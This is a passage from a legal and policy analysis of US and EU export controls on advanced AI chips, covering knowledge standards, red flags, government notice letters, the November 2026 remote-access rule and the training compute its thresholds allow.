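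General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. It works rather like a law against handling stolen goods. The buyer's purpose doesn't matter, so a hospital that runs a chip it knows is tied to a violation breaks the rule just as a missile institute would. BIS advised companies to ask their suppliers for proof of authorisation, and said that it didn't intend to take action against those who obtained a chip only to test or analyse its capabilities.

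BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. It soon replaced this statement with a warning about the risks of using them, which is closer to the law, since a violation depends on the chip's history and the user's knowledge. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped to implement the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A multinational with a data centre in China could thus face legal trouble in the US for using the chips and in China for refusing them on American instructions.

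The guidance has probably mattered more outside China than inside. A cloud company in Malaysia that needs American customers, banks or software has good reason to avoid an Ascend cluster. A Chinese company with none of these ties can use one openly, and the US appears to have published no penalty for such use alone. The guidance covers only chips at the 3A090 level. A weaker Chinese chip falls under General Prohibition 10 only if someone broke another rule in making or delivering it, for example by supplying Huawei without a licence.

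### A chip made wholly in China

In the last case, Chinese engineers design a chip with Chinese software, a Chinese factory makes it with Chinese machines, and the buyer is in China. The chip is not subject to the EAR, whatever its TPP, so BIS cannot require a licence for the sale, even if the buyer is the Chinese armed forces or is on the Entity List.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids U.S. persons to support certain activities without a licence, even if every item involved is foreign. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist the activity.

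Americans need a licence to support nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, the building of whole plants for chemical weapons ingredients, and military intelligence. BIS has added some work on advanced chipmaking in China, but exempts individual Americans employed by companies from the United States or close partner countries. These restrictions do not cover work on supercomputers, so an American engineer may install and tune 10,000 Chinese chips for a commercial laboratory in Shanghai. The engineer would need a licence to do the same work for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, which BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists as a military intelligence user.

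The supercomputer clause can still apply to American parts sold for a large cluster of Chinese accelerators, because the definition of a supercomputer doesn't depend on who made the chips. If the cluster meets that definition, an American company that knows this needs a licence to sell the server processors that manage the accelerators. The buyer could avoid this requirement by using Chinese processors throughout.

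BIS has more influence over the factories that make chips. An exporter that knows a plant in China makes advanced chips needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR that will be used to develop or produce chips there, including replacement seals and cleaning fluid. For this purpose, BIS counts logic chips as advanced if they have non-planar transistors or are made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, regardless of TPP. The rule can therefore hinder production of unlisted AI chips as well as listed ones.

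Chinese factories that make advanced chips still rely heavily on imported equipment, so few of their current products are "wholly Chinese". If a chip reaches the 3A090 level, one essential machine derived from American technology can be enough to bring it under the foreign direct product rules. This is harder to prove, because BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to check how a company in China has used American goods, and it has no right to enter a factory to see which machines made a chip.

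## How an exporter comes to know the end use

Most end-use clauses in EU and US law apply only when the exporter knows about the use, either through its own dealings with the customer or because a government has sent it a notice. For AI chips, the notices have had far more effect.

### What counts as knowledge in US law

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". "Reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning. BIS can infer awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning more.

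Suppose a purchasing agent tells a server company that the real user is an institute he would rather not name in writing. The company doesn't know that the servers are meant for weapons work. But if its managers then tell the sales staff to stop asking questions, BIS can use that instruction as evidence that the company was aware of a high probability of weapons use.

The "high probability" wording in the EAR dates from 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, uses an identical concept, which prosecutors have relied on in bribery cases for decades. BIS has only recently made much use of it. The agency's July 2025 settlement with an exporter of chip-design software depended on what the company had reason to know, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts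 to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025).

In October 2004, BIS (2004) proposed changing the definition of knowledge by adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". It also proposed a safe harbour that would protect exporters from liability if they dealt properly with warning signs. Under the proposal, an exporter could have been liable for what it carelessly failed to notice. BIS never adopted it, so an exporter that notices nothing, and hasn't deliberately avoided finding out, still has a good defence.

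As Export Law Blog pointed out, the definition of knowledge also doesn't address when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. Under BIS's guidance, a firm can be liable for what a single employee knows. GW Thompson Law questioned a case in which BIS relied on an outside tip without showing that anyone at the company had read it.

### Red flags and the duty to ask

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer says without investigating, unless it comes across a "red flag", a circumstance that should cause reasonable suspicion. If it does, it has to ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. It can ship if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale, or give BIS the facts and wait.

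The supplement forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. A policy of avoiding unwelcome information doesn't protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

Many of the supplement's red flags would apply to any trade, such as when a customer offers cash for something expensive, turns down routine installation, or names a freight company as the final destination. Others concern computing. One applies when a customer intends to build a supercomputer that would need a licence, and another when a distributor orders equipment that the supplier would normally install for the end user, and the end user is unknown. A third covered cloud companies helping foreign customers to train certain models, but it depended on the control on model weights that BIS removed in November 2026.

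### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags for AI chips. Several are simple to check:

- The customer never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began.
- The delivery address is a home, and the order is too large for personal use.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.
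- A customer that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

The guidance also recommends seven checks on new customers and cloud providers. A seller should look up when the customer was founded and who owns it, and get a signed statement of end use and written confirmation from the data centre, the latter preferably backed by a visit or an independent auditor. It should also find out whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. A data centre at or above 10 megawatts "merits additional scrutiny" because it could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train models for weapons or military intelligence.

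An H100 draws 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling double that figure, 10 megawatts will run about 7,000 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 3 megawatts, and 5,000 H20s would need about 4 megawatts. The 10-megawatt marker therefore catches very large sites but misses some that are big enough to train a strong model. It is only one reason for a closer look, and the other checks apply to smaller sites too.

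Another gap is that BIS wrote the newer red flags for chips at the level of 3A090.a and for servers containing those chips, so a company selling an unlisted chip has only the older, general list to go by. It could still check for the newer red flags voluntarily, and would have a better defence if it did.

BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) came out the same day. It describes three activities that may need a licence: supplying chips to a cloud provider that will train models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, transferring chips already in a data centre to that use, and, for Americans, helping with the training. In each case the person must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter therefore needs to know about the training and about what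 will happen to the model afterwards, which the customer may not have decided. (BIS can add foreign firms that train such models to the Entity List even if they have broken no rule.)

Law firms largely agreed on the purpose of these documents. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) described them as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks under threat of enforcement. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* explained that skipping the recommended checks is not itself a violation, but that BIS could treat it as wilful avoidance of facts. Hughes Hubbard (2025) expected BIS to use the guidance to build cases based on "high probability".

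BIS also used guidance to announce that Huawei's Ascend chips probably resulted from export violations, which made it harder for buyers to claim ignorance. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described this as conferring BIS's own knowledge on the industry.

### "Aware" and "grounds for suspecting" in EU law

The EU regulation doesn't define "aware". Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines on surveillance exports, the word means positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so a mere possibility isn't enough, but exporters should also take steps to find out about the risks. Member states may adopt a lower standard, "grounds for suspecting", which is closer to a test of the facts the exporter had. National courts decide how to apply both phrases and may reach different results.

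| Standard | What the authority must prove about the exporter | Are unexplained red flags enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US "knowledge" | It knew of the use, or was aware of a high probability of it | Sometimes, because BIS can infer awareness from wilful avoidance |
| EU "aware" | It knew that the goods were intended for the use | Usually not, though they help to show what it knew |
| EU "grounds for suspecting" | It had facts that gave reason to suspect the use | Usually yes |

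A missile manufacturer owns a tenth of the Shanghai laboratory. That stake might be enough to trigger the control in Sweden or Finland, but a German prosecutor would need further evidence, such as an email in which the laboratory promised its shareholder computing time. An American exporter would have to ask the laboratory about the stake. It could ship if the answer was convincing, but if it shipped without a convincing answer, it would risk a finding that it had knowledge.

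The proof required also depends on the kind of proceeding. In the United States, BIS can impose a civil penalty if the evidence makes a violation more likely than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exporter broke the law wilfully, which is harder to prove from red flags alone.

### When the government supplies the knowledge

BIS can send an exporter an "is informed" letter stating that it needs a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. It can also give this notice by telephone if it confirms it in writing within two working days. Once notified, the exporter needs a licence whatever it believes about the customer. To prove a violation, BIS has to show that the exporter received the notice and shipped without a licence.

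BIS also sends weaker "red flag" letters, described in its July 2024 guidance, in which it warns a company that a customer may be diverting goods and leaves the company to investigate.

#### Nvidia and AMD, August 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. The stated reason was the risk of military use or diversion to a military user. The requirement could affect about $400 million of sales to China that Nvidia had expected that quarter. AMD also received a notice, which stopped exports of its MI250 chip.

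No entry on the control list covered these chips at the time. Converge Digest reported that the letter also applied to any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Six weeks later, BIS released the rule that put such chips on the list, with much the same two conditions. Nvidia then designed the A800 to fall outside them.

#### TSMC, November 2024

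After TechInsights found TSMC silicon in Huawei's Ascend 910B, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop, from 11 November 2024, supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on processes of 7 nanometres or finer. Neither Commerce nor TSMC published the letter. As reported, the order applied based on the manufacturing process and the type of chip, so it would have covered designs below the cut-offs in 3A090.

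The letter bound only TSMC. In January 2025, about two months after it took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule requiring all factories to presume that advanced logic chips are listed.

#### Nvidia's H20, April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first announced, because it could reuse some materials. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter. AMD, which needed a licence for its MI308, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

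The government soon changed its mind. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it that it would get licences, and in August the government began granting them. A few days later President Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and the large orders never came. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales to customers billed in China fell from $3.7 billion in the quarter to July 2024 to $2.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

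#### How much the letters prove

The letters show that the US government can restrict an unlisted chip within days by naming the chip, setting a performance level for one company's future chips, or naming a manufacturing process. Changing the list takes months, and the H20 had been on sale for more than a year without a change that covered it.

The letters BIS sent Nvidia in 2022 and 2025 are weaker evidence that exporters can screen end uses. Nvidia learned nothing about any particular customer from them, and the licence requirement covered commercial internet companies as well as military institutes. In effect, BIS added the chips to a private list and gave an end use as its reason. An EU authority might try the same under Article 4(1) of the dual-use regulation, which only requires it to say that the goods "may be" intended for a named use. But it would need to connect a whole product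 line to weapons work, or to a military use if it treated China as under an arms embargo.

### Objections to the letters

One objection to these letters is that they can be kept secret. Nvidia's became public because companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about large losses. A private start-up could receive the same letter without anyone else hearing of it, and its lawyers couldn't compare it with letters to other firms. BIS can reply that a letter often rests on intelligence, and that publishing it would show buyers which purchases the government has noticed. That is a good reason to withhold the name of a suspect laboratory, but a weak reason to keep quiet about a restriction on every sale of a chip to China, since the customers find out as soon as deliveries stop.

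Critics also complain that nobody outside government can comment before a letter takes effect, but US export rules are themselves exempt from the usual duty to consult the public in advance. According to the National Law Review, the rule on rented compute took effect the day it was published in November 2026, and BIS accepted comments for 60 days afterwards. A published rule does come with an explanation, though, and officials have to answer comments if they revise it.

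A letter also binds only the company that receives it. Nvidia's letter would not have required a distributor in Singapore holding H20s to get a licence, although news of the letter might have counted as a red flag. The TSMC letter did not stop a Chinese designer from approaching Samsung. BIS can address this by writing to every major seller, which is practical for AI chips because the market has so few, and by turning the letter into a general rule, as it did in 2022 and 2025. But it can't expect a Chinese chip maker to comply with a letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls mainly help such rivals.

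The quick reversals are harder to defend. In late May 2025 BIS sent letters restricting sales to China by the main American suppliers of chip-design software, and it withdrew them in early July, during trade talks. The H20 requirement lasted about four months before the government began granting licences. Supporters can say that a restriction that is easy to withdraw suits a fast-moving technology, and that a mistake in the control list would take longer to fix. But Nvidia had already written off its H20 inventory, and if officials trade away a restriction they justified by military risk, exporters and allied governments will find the next justification less convincing.

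### What a seller can see

An exporter can tell little from an order for chips about whether they will be used for training, because the owner can switch them between uses after delivery. Any harmful use of the trained model may come later still. A laboratory might train a general language model this year and license it to a military institute next year, when the seller's only remaining contact with the laboratory is a warranty.

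The size of a project is much easier to see. An order for 5,000 accelerators is unusual, and a customer that also buys the fast switches needed to make them work as one machine is probably planning to train models, since a service that only runs finished models can manage with weaker links between its servers. The electricity demand is visible too, because a site that needs several megawatts has to negotiate a connection with a power company, often long before the chips arrive. Suppliers' engineers may also help plan the hall, so they would know how close together the racks will stand.

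The supercomputer clause depends on how much computing power is installed in one space. When the H20 letter became public, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quoted a group that said Tencent and DeepSeek had probably breached the clause. The group said Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The cluster that DeepSeek reported for V3 was too small for the clause unless other machines shared the space. A supplier that helped with the installation could settle either claim, but an outsider would need the floor plans.

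A seller can reasonably be expected to know the facts that trigger a clause based on size or location, but mostly not those that trigger a clause based on the model's purpose, unless the customer is careless or the government sends a warning. Information about size and location also becomes less reliable when a buyer splits its order among distributors or buys through a trader, who may not know where the chips will go.

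### What a cloud operator can see

A company that rents out its chips knows more, and goes on learning for as long as the contract lasts.

| Question | Chip seller | Cloud operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The buyer's name, address and owners, at the time of sale | The account holder and who pays, but not the clients of a reseller |
| How much compute is in use together? | An estimate from the order and the delivery address | The exact number of chips, and how they are connected |
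| Is it training? | A guess from the design of the cluster | A good guess from weeks of power use and network traffic |
| What is the model for? | What the buyer says | What the customer says, and sometimes what it publishes |
| What if the use changes? | It may hear through a repair request | It may notice, and it can cut off access |

A large training run typically occupies the same block of chips for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic between them, while public use of a finished model rises and falls with the time of day. The distinction is imperfect because a customer can run a finished model around the clock to generate data, and reinforcement learning mixes training with running the model. An operator can usually recognise the pattern without reading the customer's files, which contracts and privacy law may forbid. But training a model to design medicines produces the same pattern as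 training one to design pathogens.

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS already suggested that chip sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they are not giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models. This went further than the catch-all clauses, which applied only if the model was for weapons or military intelligence. It was also a more practical question, since a cloud provider can find out where a customer is headquartered more easily than what a model will be used for in two years.

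A chip seller still depends on the data centre operator to disclose the end use, and the operator may prefer not to. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule on rented compute, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited end use if the data centre won't provide the information.

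## Licensing remote access to computing power

A company that rents computing power does not receive the chips. For years, BIS therefore took the position that export law did not apply to the rental, so a Chinese company could use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy. The agency moved away from this position in steps, and in November 2026 it created § 744.24 of the EAR, which requires a licence for listed chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.

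### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It took a similar view of foreign customers using software on an American server, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

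Shipping chips to a Malaysian data centre was still an export and might need a licence, but customers' remote use of the chips was a service.

BIS narrowed the gap in October 2023. Its new § 744.23(a)(3) required a licence to send listed chips to countries that otherwise needed none, if the chips were "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, another Group D:5 country or Macau. The regulation's example was a cloud provider headquartered in China with premises in another country. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to fill its own data centre in Singapore with H100s, but the clause did not expressly mention renting them from a Singaporean company. The National Law Review links this difference to a rise in chip imports by Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

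### Four attempts to cover rented compute

#### Identity checks by American cloud companies

In January 2024 BIS proposed rules that would apply to American cloud companies whether or not they exported anything. Each company would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers, record details such as their addresses, payment sources and IP addresses, and make its foreign resellers do the same. BIS could also have restricted accounts held by particular foreign people or by customers in particular countries.

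The proposal would also have required providers to tell the government within 15 days if a foreign customer rented capacity to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 gave a provisional definition of such models, based on more than 10^26 training operations and a very large cluster. A provider could have applied this definition by looking at the size of the job, without judging the customer's purpose.

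BIS had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. The training reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked that month. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the same month BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for listed chips almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners could get chips under a licence exception, while arms-embargoed countries remained largely cut off. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* explains that in the middle tier, how an application was handled depended on whether the country had used up its TPP quota. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, were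 exempt.

Large cloud companies could apply for a trusted status that let them build data centres without a licence for each shipment. One condition of this status was that an American or partner-country company could install no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-law website.

These quotas would have limited rented compute indirectly, by limiting how many chips there were to rent. The control on model weights would have added a second limit, because a cloud company that trained an advanced closed model for a foreign customer could have needed a licence to export the weights. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed it.

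#### The policy statement of May 2025

BIS at first replaced the Diffusion Rule with guidance. BIS (2025) called its policy statement on training models for D:5 companies an update to the earlier advisory opinions, but based it on the existing end-use clauses. The licence requirement still depended on knowledge of a weapons or military intelligence purpose. The statement also dealt only with training, so it did not cover running a finished model for a Chinese customer.

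A Malaysian data centre could therefore train a commercial chatbot for a Beijing company without a licence under these clauses. A chip supplier that knew how many chips the company was renting, and for how long, had no duty unless it also knew of a prohibited purpose.

In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS warned exporters that they still needed licences for listed chips meant for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, BIS explained that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had outlasted it. BIS (2026) also told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with the EAR.

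#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress also considered amending the statute through the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items subject to the EAR, through the internet or a cloud service, as well as physical exports. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the new chip controls had drawn attention to what many saw as a gap in the agency's powers. The House passed the bill, and BIS had urged Congress to enact it, but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule.

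### How section 744.24 works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It added a section that requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer certain items if the person doing so knows that they are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The data centre can be in any foreign country.

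Section 744.24 covers only the chips in 3A090 (except memory sold separately), the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It is an end-use control with a numerical threshold, not a catch-all for unlisted chips. A data centre in Malaysia could rent 10,000 H20s to a Chinese laboratory without a licence under this section, although their combined TPP is about 23.7 million. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the covered chips in a group, so the H20s add nothing to it.

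The section makes the most difference in countries such as Germany and Japan, where American companies can usually send listed chips without a licence. A company now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre receiving the chips will serve enough Chinese demand.

#### Which customers count

A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Volvo Cars has its head office in Sweden, but its majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou. If Volvo rented a thousand H100s in Stockholm to train driver-assistance software, the chips' supplier would apparently need a licence, but not if the customer were a German-owned carmaker.

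According to Holland & Knight, the BIS control also covers some indirect access, extending to a customer from another country that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The last condition, read literally, could cover very common business arrangements, such as a French developer renting a large cluster in Norway and selling a bank in Shanghai access to its chatbot, though it is unclear how much of the developer's capacity would count.

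The published summaries also differ on how to count compute across several customers. Some describe a limit for "companies", and others a limit for "a company". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 100 H100s from one data centre, together they would have 15.8 million TPP, which is over the threshold, but each alone would have 1.6 million. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, which would not be enough if BIS adds all the start-ups together.

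#### Linked data centres

An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. BIS counts data centres as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if only a digital network connects them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity they rent to D:5 customers from the rest.

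#### What a seller has to find out

The rule applies when a chip seller has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, in the usual EAR sense. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must obtain the data centre's customer checks and be able to hand them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company can't escape the rule by spinning off a foreign subsidiary. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the red flag before shipping.

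This presumption matters more than the rest of the section to a seller without good information. Under the weapons clauses, a seller who asks no questions may avoid liability if nothing about the order looked suspicious, but under § 744.24 the seller has to ask every foreign data centre about its customers, or it will have no records to show BIS.

BIS can also require a licence by issuing a notice if it sees an unacceptable risk that specified items will go to a restricted data centre. Published accounts do not make clear whether such a notice could name an unlisted chip.

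#### After the chips arrive

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H200s for local customers and later rents 800 of them to a company in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. The operator needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand or a different company imported them.

A seller who ships without a licence must therefore warn the recipient about this duty and keep a record of the warning. The usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts also does not apply, so a Taiwanese company that builds American chips into its own servers must follow the same restrictions when it sells those servers.

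Under a separate provision, a data centre that was already supplying a significant amount of compute to D:5 companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues to supply them without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

#### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the customer uses the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The exception doesn't cover any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that incorporates a model that does. Anyone relying on the exception must send BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and a description of the checks.

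The operator has to distinguish a recommender from a language model running on the same chips, which may be difficult if the customer's data is private. Some recommenders now use language models to interpret product descriptions, and these would lose the exception. Katten also found that the preamble contradicts the exception, because BIS says there that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten recommends confirming with BIS that the exception is available.

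#### How BIS reviews applications

No EAR licence exception applies unless BIS says otherwise, and the agency reviews applications case by case. It usually presumes denial for direct sales of listed chips to Chinese companies. A company in Beijing might therefore have a better chance of a licence to rent access to a Japanese firm's B200s than to buy its own. This is defensible because the Japanese firm can cut off access, whereas nobody could recover chips the Beijing company owned.

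### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. It would take 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s, according to the National Law Review. If a complete installation needs about 1,400 watts for each H100, one with 758 chips draws about one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS called for extra scrutiny at ten times that size.

Dividing TPP by the bit length gives the number of operations, so at 16-bit precision 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of the peak. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster does 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second, and a training run takes the following time:

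| Training run | Operations | Time at the threshold, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^22 | 2.3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run (estimate) | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| The EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^25 | About 13 months |
| The threshold in California and New York | 10^26 | About 10.5 years |

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours give a similar answer for V3: on 758 chips, the run would take 153 days, or five months.

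The threshold is thus a serious obstacle to frontier training in one place. To finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days at the same utilisation, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s, almost 39 times the permitted number. But a customer willing to wait can train a model like V3 without any supplier needing a licence. If algorithmic progress continued at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that matched V3 two years later would take only 16 days at the threshold.

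The threshold, as published accounts describe it, does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it and can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. A customer that rents 700 for three years stays below it and can perform 2.6 × 10^25, more than a hundred times as many and well above the EU's threshold. A limit on total operations would treat these customers more sensibly, though sellers would find it harder to predict whether a data centre would exceed it.

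The limit may be more restrictive for companies that run finished models for the public. BIS wrote the rule to cover running models as well as training them. DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that its entire online service had used an average of about 1,800 H800s over a day, some 2.4 times the threshold. Any Chinese company running a popular chatbot on foreign servers would soon need its supplier or data centre to apply for a licence, unless it used unlisted chips.

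### Dividing the capacity among providers

Computing power is counted separately for each data centre or linked group. If a laboratory in Shanghai rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, each provider would supply 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold, but the laboratory could use 7,500 chips in total.

The laboratory could use the clusters separately. Ten clusters of this size could train ten different models on the scale of V3 in about four months, or test many ideas before a larger run elsewhere. Such experiments are a large part of the cost of developing a model, and they don't need fast links between sites.

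Combining the clusters in a single run is harder, but methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo make it possible in principle. With no loss of efficiency, ten clusters would reach 10^25 operations in about 39 days, and 39 clusters would reach 10^26 in about 100 days. A real run would lose some efficiency, and nobody has publicly shown that this works at such a scale.

It is uncertain whether a shared run would make the ten data centres "linked". Their operators don't pool resources, but the customer would have joined them by a digital connection to work on one job. Even if BIS took the broader view, each provider would see only its own 750 busy chips and an occasional large transfer to an outside address. The section doesn't require providers to compare customer lists, and BIS gets no routine report of rentals below the threshold. A provider that learned of the other contracts might have knowledge,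 but the laboratory has little reason to mention them. (Some researchers have proposed shared customer checks for this reason.)

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the rule appears to expand that authority, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide as well as chip exports. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which puts it in the awkward position of having asked Congress for a power it now appears to claim it already has.

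BIS's case is strongest when an American company ships chips to a data centre. The shipment is clearly an export, and end-use clauses have always made the licence requirement depend on how the buyer will use the goods. A seller needs a licence to export a laptop that will be used to help design a nuclear weapon, although designing a weapon is not itself an export. In the same way, BIS can argue that it is licensing the chip's export, not the rental of its computing power. The preamble calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

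The argument is weaker for an operator that already has the chips. BIS relies on the rule that a change of end use abroad is an in-country transfer. But if a data centre rents a server to a bank one day and to a Chinese laboratory the next, the operator still owns the server and ships nothing. The server's end use has changed only if "use" means running a particular customer's job. The new rule depends on that reading, but the 2009 opinion suggests that "use" means operating a data centre.

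The 90-day licence for existing rentals is the hardest part to justify. These data centres may have bought their chips lawfully and changed nothing since, and WilmerHale observes that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The stated consequence of ignoring the deadline is future export restrictions, not a penalty for breaking a rule. BIS seems to be using its control over the next generation of chips to influence how operators use their current ones. This may well work, since few operators can do without American chips.

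A company would struggle to challenge the rule directly, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual court review. It could still dispute BIS's reading of the law as a defence against a penalty. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale saw evidence of a split within the government. The origin doesn't make the rule unlawful, but it may explain the undefined word "significant" and the contradiction over recommender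 systems.

### The claim about majority use

BIS's second legal claim in the preamble was about § 744.23(a)(3), the October 2023 clause. It said that chips in a data centre had always been "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country if that entity was the data centre's exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the total compute. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

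The majority test has no minimum size. A data centre with 200 H100s that rents 120 to a Chinese company is far below the threshold in § 744.24, but its chips are covered because the Chinese company uses 60 per cent of them. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 4,000 to the same company is not covered by the majority test, but it is covered by the § 744.24 threshold.

The wording of the older clause gives BIS some support, since "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A supplier that fills a building with H100s at one Chinese tenant's request could hardly deny that the chips are for that tenant.

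However, the example BIS gave in 2023 did not involve a company renting computing power. The advisory opinions treated renting as a service, and BIS had not withdrawn them. The strongest evidence against the claim is the policy statement of May 2025, under which the need for a licence depended on a weapons or military intelligence purpose. If a general requirement already covered the most obvious cases, in which one Chinese customer rented most of a data centre, it would have been strange for the statement to omit it.

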